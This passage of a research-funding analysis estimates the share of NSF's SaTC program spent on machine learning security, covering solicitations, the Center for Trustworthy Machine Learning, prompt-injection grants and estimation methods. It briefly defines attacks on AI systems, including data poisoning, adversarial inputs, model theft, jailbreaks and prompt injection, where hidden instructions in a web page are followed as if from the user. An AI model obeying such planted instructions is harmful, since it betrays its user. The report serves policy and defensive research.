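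The nearest published analysis covers AI grants, not SaTC. For *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, sorted a random sample of 500 grants from NSF's computing directorate for fiscal 2018 to 2022 by hand. It estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the directorate's AI money went mainly to "trustworthy AI", including about 6 percent to robustness and safety. But that last category also includes work on models that fail on unfamiliar data without being attacked, and the sample came from all the directorate's programs.

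### How the subject entered the solicitations

By fiscal 2020 at the latest, NSF was asking for work on adversarial machine learning. In solicitation 19-603, it listed threats to models during training (such as data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples), during deployment (such as altered inputs that fool a finished model) and in the reuse of models. NSF noted that it had expanded its description of data science that year, so some of this wording was probably new.

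SaTC was already funding machine learning security in August 2018, when a Small award to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began, according to *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a project page on CPS-VO, a website for NSF-funded researchers. A Medium project at Columbia University began the same month. CPS-VO's *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI* says it dealt with attacks such as making a system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

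For fiscal 2024, NSF added generative AI security to the topics in solicitation 24-504. NSF invited work on using generative AI to improve security, on the risks it poses to security, and on the security of generative AI systems themselves, which is the only one of the three that is machine learning security.

AI then went from being part of one of 16 topics to being named in one of five. NSF's examples under "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence" in 25-515 include "adversarial machine learning and other attacks on AI systems themselves" and "privacy-preserving machine learning". NSF doesn't set a budget for each topic, and a project can fall under several, so this doesn't mean that AI gets a fifth of the money.

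The rule on offensive research has also become stricter. Under 24-504, NSF discouraged work focused mainly on offensive techniques if it would harm existing infrastructure or conflict with ethics or law. In 25-515, such work is "out of scope", especially where it might do harm. Many papers in machine learning security present a new attack, so the two computer scientists who want to study attacks on image classifiers would be wise to make defenses a large part of their proposal.

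### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

The largest award clearly devoted to machine learning security went to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a Frontier project led by Patrick McDaniel at Penn State. The other members were Stanford, UC Berkeley, UC San Diego, the University of Virginia and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Penn State put the grant at $9.98 million over five years. EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* reported the award on October 24, 2018.

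The center had three lines of research, according to NSF:

- defending a trained model against adversarial inputs
- finding rigorous ways to measure how robust a model and its training data are
- working out how attackers could abuse generative models, and how to stop them.

The last of these included ways to prevent model theft, in which an attacker copies a model by interacting with it.

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning's influence on policy is easier to trace than its scientific results. One of its posters lists a 2020 policy briefing on deepfakes and disinformation, and a 2021 vision document on cybersecurity and machine learning for NSF and its German counterpart. In the fall of 2022, SaTC staff asked McDaniel and Farinaz Koushanfar to set out a vision for the next ten years of NSF-funded security research. NSF cites the resulting *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision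 Statement* (2023) as an influence on SaTC 2.0.

The center's share of funding depends on which total it is compared with. NSF announced the award as part of a $78.2 million portfolio of more than 225 new projects, so the award made up about 13 percent of that year's new money. It was about 6 percent of the more than $160 million that NSF said it had invested in security and privacy across the agency in fiscal 2018. Spread over five years, the grant comes to $2 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the roughly $79 million that NSF spent on SaTC outside education in each of 2018 and 2021. This last figure is the fairest measure of the center's share of spending in an ordinary year.

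### Grants on language models

More recent SaTC projects deal with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Penn State's *Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a Medium project that runs from October 2025 to September 2029. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The researchers plan to study how these attacks work, develop ways to prevent, detect and trace them, and release their tools as open source.

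GrantEngine, a site that copies NSF award records, lists one award for this project at up to $220,000. That is probably one university's share, because the project is collaborative and Medium projects started at just over $600,000 under the rules before SaTC 2.0.

NSF has also funded related work outside SaTC. Penn State's *Cybersecurity Training and Curriculum Design for Large Language Model Research Workforce*, which covers prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), was funded through another NSF program, CyberTraining. NSF also gave $250,000 for a National Academies workshop on securing AI, according to a copy of the award record for *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*. The record doesn't show whether SaTC paid for it.

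| Project | Start | Program | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | October 2018 | SaTC, Frontier | $9.98 million |
| Adversarially robust machine learning, MIT | August 2018 | SaTC, Small | At most $500,000 under the size limit |
| Testing and verifying neural networks, Columbia | August 2018 | SaTC, Medium | At most $1.2 million under the size limit |
| Prompt injection, Penn State and others | October 2025 | SaTC, Medium | $220,000 in one record; whole project probably over $600,000 |
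| National Academies workshop on securing AI | Not given | Unclear | $250,000 |

### How to estimate the share from award records

NSF publishes a searchable database of its awards, with a title, abstract and amount for each. The Federation's method would work for SaTC with a few changes:

1. Select every award funded by SaTC that started in a given fiscal year, and keep the full list as the denominator.
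2. Search the titles and abstracts with a deliberately broad set of terms. The Federation's AI search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them irrelevant, because it preferred false matches to missed grants.
3. Read each match, or a random sample if there are too many, and decide whether the project mainly concerns attacks on machine learning systems or defenses for them.
4. Combine the separate awards that belong to one collaborative project.
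5. Add up the amounts and divide by the total for the full list.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because the center's funding is split across several awards. Grantome, another site with copies of grant records, lists Penn State's own award at $2,954,421, only 30 percent of the center's total. HigherGov lists an award in Madison, Wisconsin, with the same abstract. Counting only the lead university's record would miss about $7 million. If every record were treated as a separate project, the center would be counted several times.

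Some projects only partly concern machine learning security, so a yes-or-no decision will overstate or understate them. The alternative is to give each project a weight between 0 and 1:

share = sum of (amount × weight) ÷ sum of amounts

If 60 percent of a $900,000 project concerned attacks on classifiers and the rest concerned malware detection, $540,000 would count toward machine learning security. *Mapping the "long tail" of research funding* (2020) used this kind of weighting on 201 abstracts from NSF's astronomy division, using software to estimate how strongly each abstract belonged to each topic. The approach can handle much larger collections. *Identifying Information Technology Research Trends through Text Mining of NSF Awards* (Varlioglu, Said and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 50,780 abstracts from the computing directorate. For a few hundred SaTC awards a year, though, reading the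 abstracts is probably more reliable.

### A small sample

A quicker test is to count the relevant titles in CPS-VO's *Project Highlight Slides*, which lists projects from SaTC's 2022 meeting of grant holders. It has 341 titles and generally puts a collaborative project's awards on one line. Judging by the titles alone, about 14 projects (4 percent) concern attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. These include the Penn State center, a project on backdoors in neural networks, and one on "spinning" language models to produce propaganda.

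Another four are about private learning, which brings the count to 18. Five more are hard to classify, such as an education project called "Secure and Private Artificial Intelligence" and a study of filtering spam when spammers adapt. Including them gives 23, just under 7 percent.

These are shares of projects, not money, and the center cost far more than a typical project. One way around this is to treat the center separately:

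| Step | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Other machine learning security projects | 13 of 340 | 22 of 340 |
| Their share of the remaining $77 million a year | $3 million | $5 million |
| The center's yearly average | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $5 million | $7 million |
| Share of $79 million | 6 percent | 9 percent |

The calculation uses NSF's 2021 spending outside education and assumes that the other machine learning security projects cost as much as the average project on the list. If they were mostly Small awards, the true figure is lower.

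The list isn't a random sample either. It covers projects with slides from one meeting, and some of the titles seem to come from research papers. It also includes work from other programs, including a project on housing for formerly homeless people. The estimate is good enough to rule out a share of 1 percent or 30 percent, but not to choose between 5 and 10 percent.

The center's grant was due to end in September 2023. Without it, the same shares would come to $3 million to $5 million a year. Of the roughly 60 research awards NSF expects to make each year under 25-515, about two to four would be for machine learning security. The number is probably higher by now, because NSF made AI much more prominent in its last two solicitations, but there is no newer list to confirm this.

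### What could distort the estimate

The biggest risk is counting projects that use machine learning to defend something else. A little over 40 project titles on the CPS-VO list contain "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "neural networks", but only seven of those projects are among the 14 on machine learning security. Most of the others use AI to catch insiders, phishing or malware, or teach students about AI. Searching titles for these terms also misses the other seven machine learning security projects, including the one on language models. Searching abstracts would find more of them, but it would also bring in more false matches.

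Whether privacy-preserving learning counts as machine learning security depends on the definition. Working out from a model's answers whether someone's medical record was in its training data is an attack on the model, but letting hospitals train a model together without sharing records is closer to ordinary data protection. Including this work raises the count in the small sample only from 14 to 18, but it could determine whether funding appears to be growing. The Federation found that privacy's share of AI grant money rose from under 1 percent in 2018 to about 5 or 6 percent in 2022, while robustness showed no clear trend.

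A single large award can also change the total, depending on whether it is counted. NSF has funded a center for confidential computing, led by Indiana University, that uses protected areas of computer chips to keep data safe while programs use it. One application is training models on private data. Counting the whole center as machine learning security would overstate the total, but leaving it out would omit some relevant work. It is best to report a narrow total that excludes such awards and a broad one that includes them.

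The field's vocabulary also changes. A search for "adversarial" and "robust", based on projects from 2018, could miss a 2025 project on prompt injection. A search for "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" would find almost nothing from 2018, making it look as if the field had started from zero. Using one broad list of terms for every year avoids the worst of these errors.

If SaTC and another program split a $1 million project, counting all of it overstates SaTC's contribution. When the award record doesn't give the split, the project should go on a separate line. Recent records may also understate continuing grants, because they may include only the installments NSF has committed so far.

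### Why NSF's AI total cannot stand in for it

NSF does publish a total for AI, which its fiscal 2026 request put at $635.65 million for 2024, including $342.18 million in the computing directorate. That total is more than four times the NSF-wide SaTC budget line for 2021, but it covers AI research of every kind, including work to make models more capable and to apply them in other sciences.

AI funding and SaTC funding partly overlap. A grant on adversarial examples could count toward both, while a cryptography grant would normally count only toward SaTC and a grant for a better translation model only toward AI.

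The total also depends on who counts it and how. GovCIO Media reported that NSF funded over $800 million in AI-related activities in fiscal 2023, compared with $635.65 million in the 2024 plan. NSF may have used a wider definition for the 2023 figure, since a real cut of that size would have been surprising when AI was a growing priority.

Multiplying the AI figure by the Federation's 6 percent for robustness gives about $21 million a year for the computing directorate. This is a useful check, because SaTC's $5 million to $7 million should be smaller. But the $21 million estimate applies shares from 2018 to 2022 to a 2024 budget, and it includes ordinary reliability research and programs outside SaTC.

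The AI total also doesn't reliably show whether funding for machine learning security is rising or falling. The 2026 request would have raised the total 3 percent above the 2024 plan while cutting the computing directorate's whole budget by 65 percent. If Congress had agreed, NSF's reported AI spending could have risen in a year when SaTC probably had much less money for protecting AI systems from attack.
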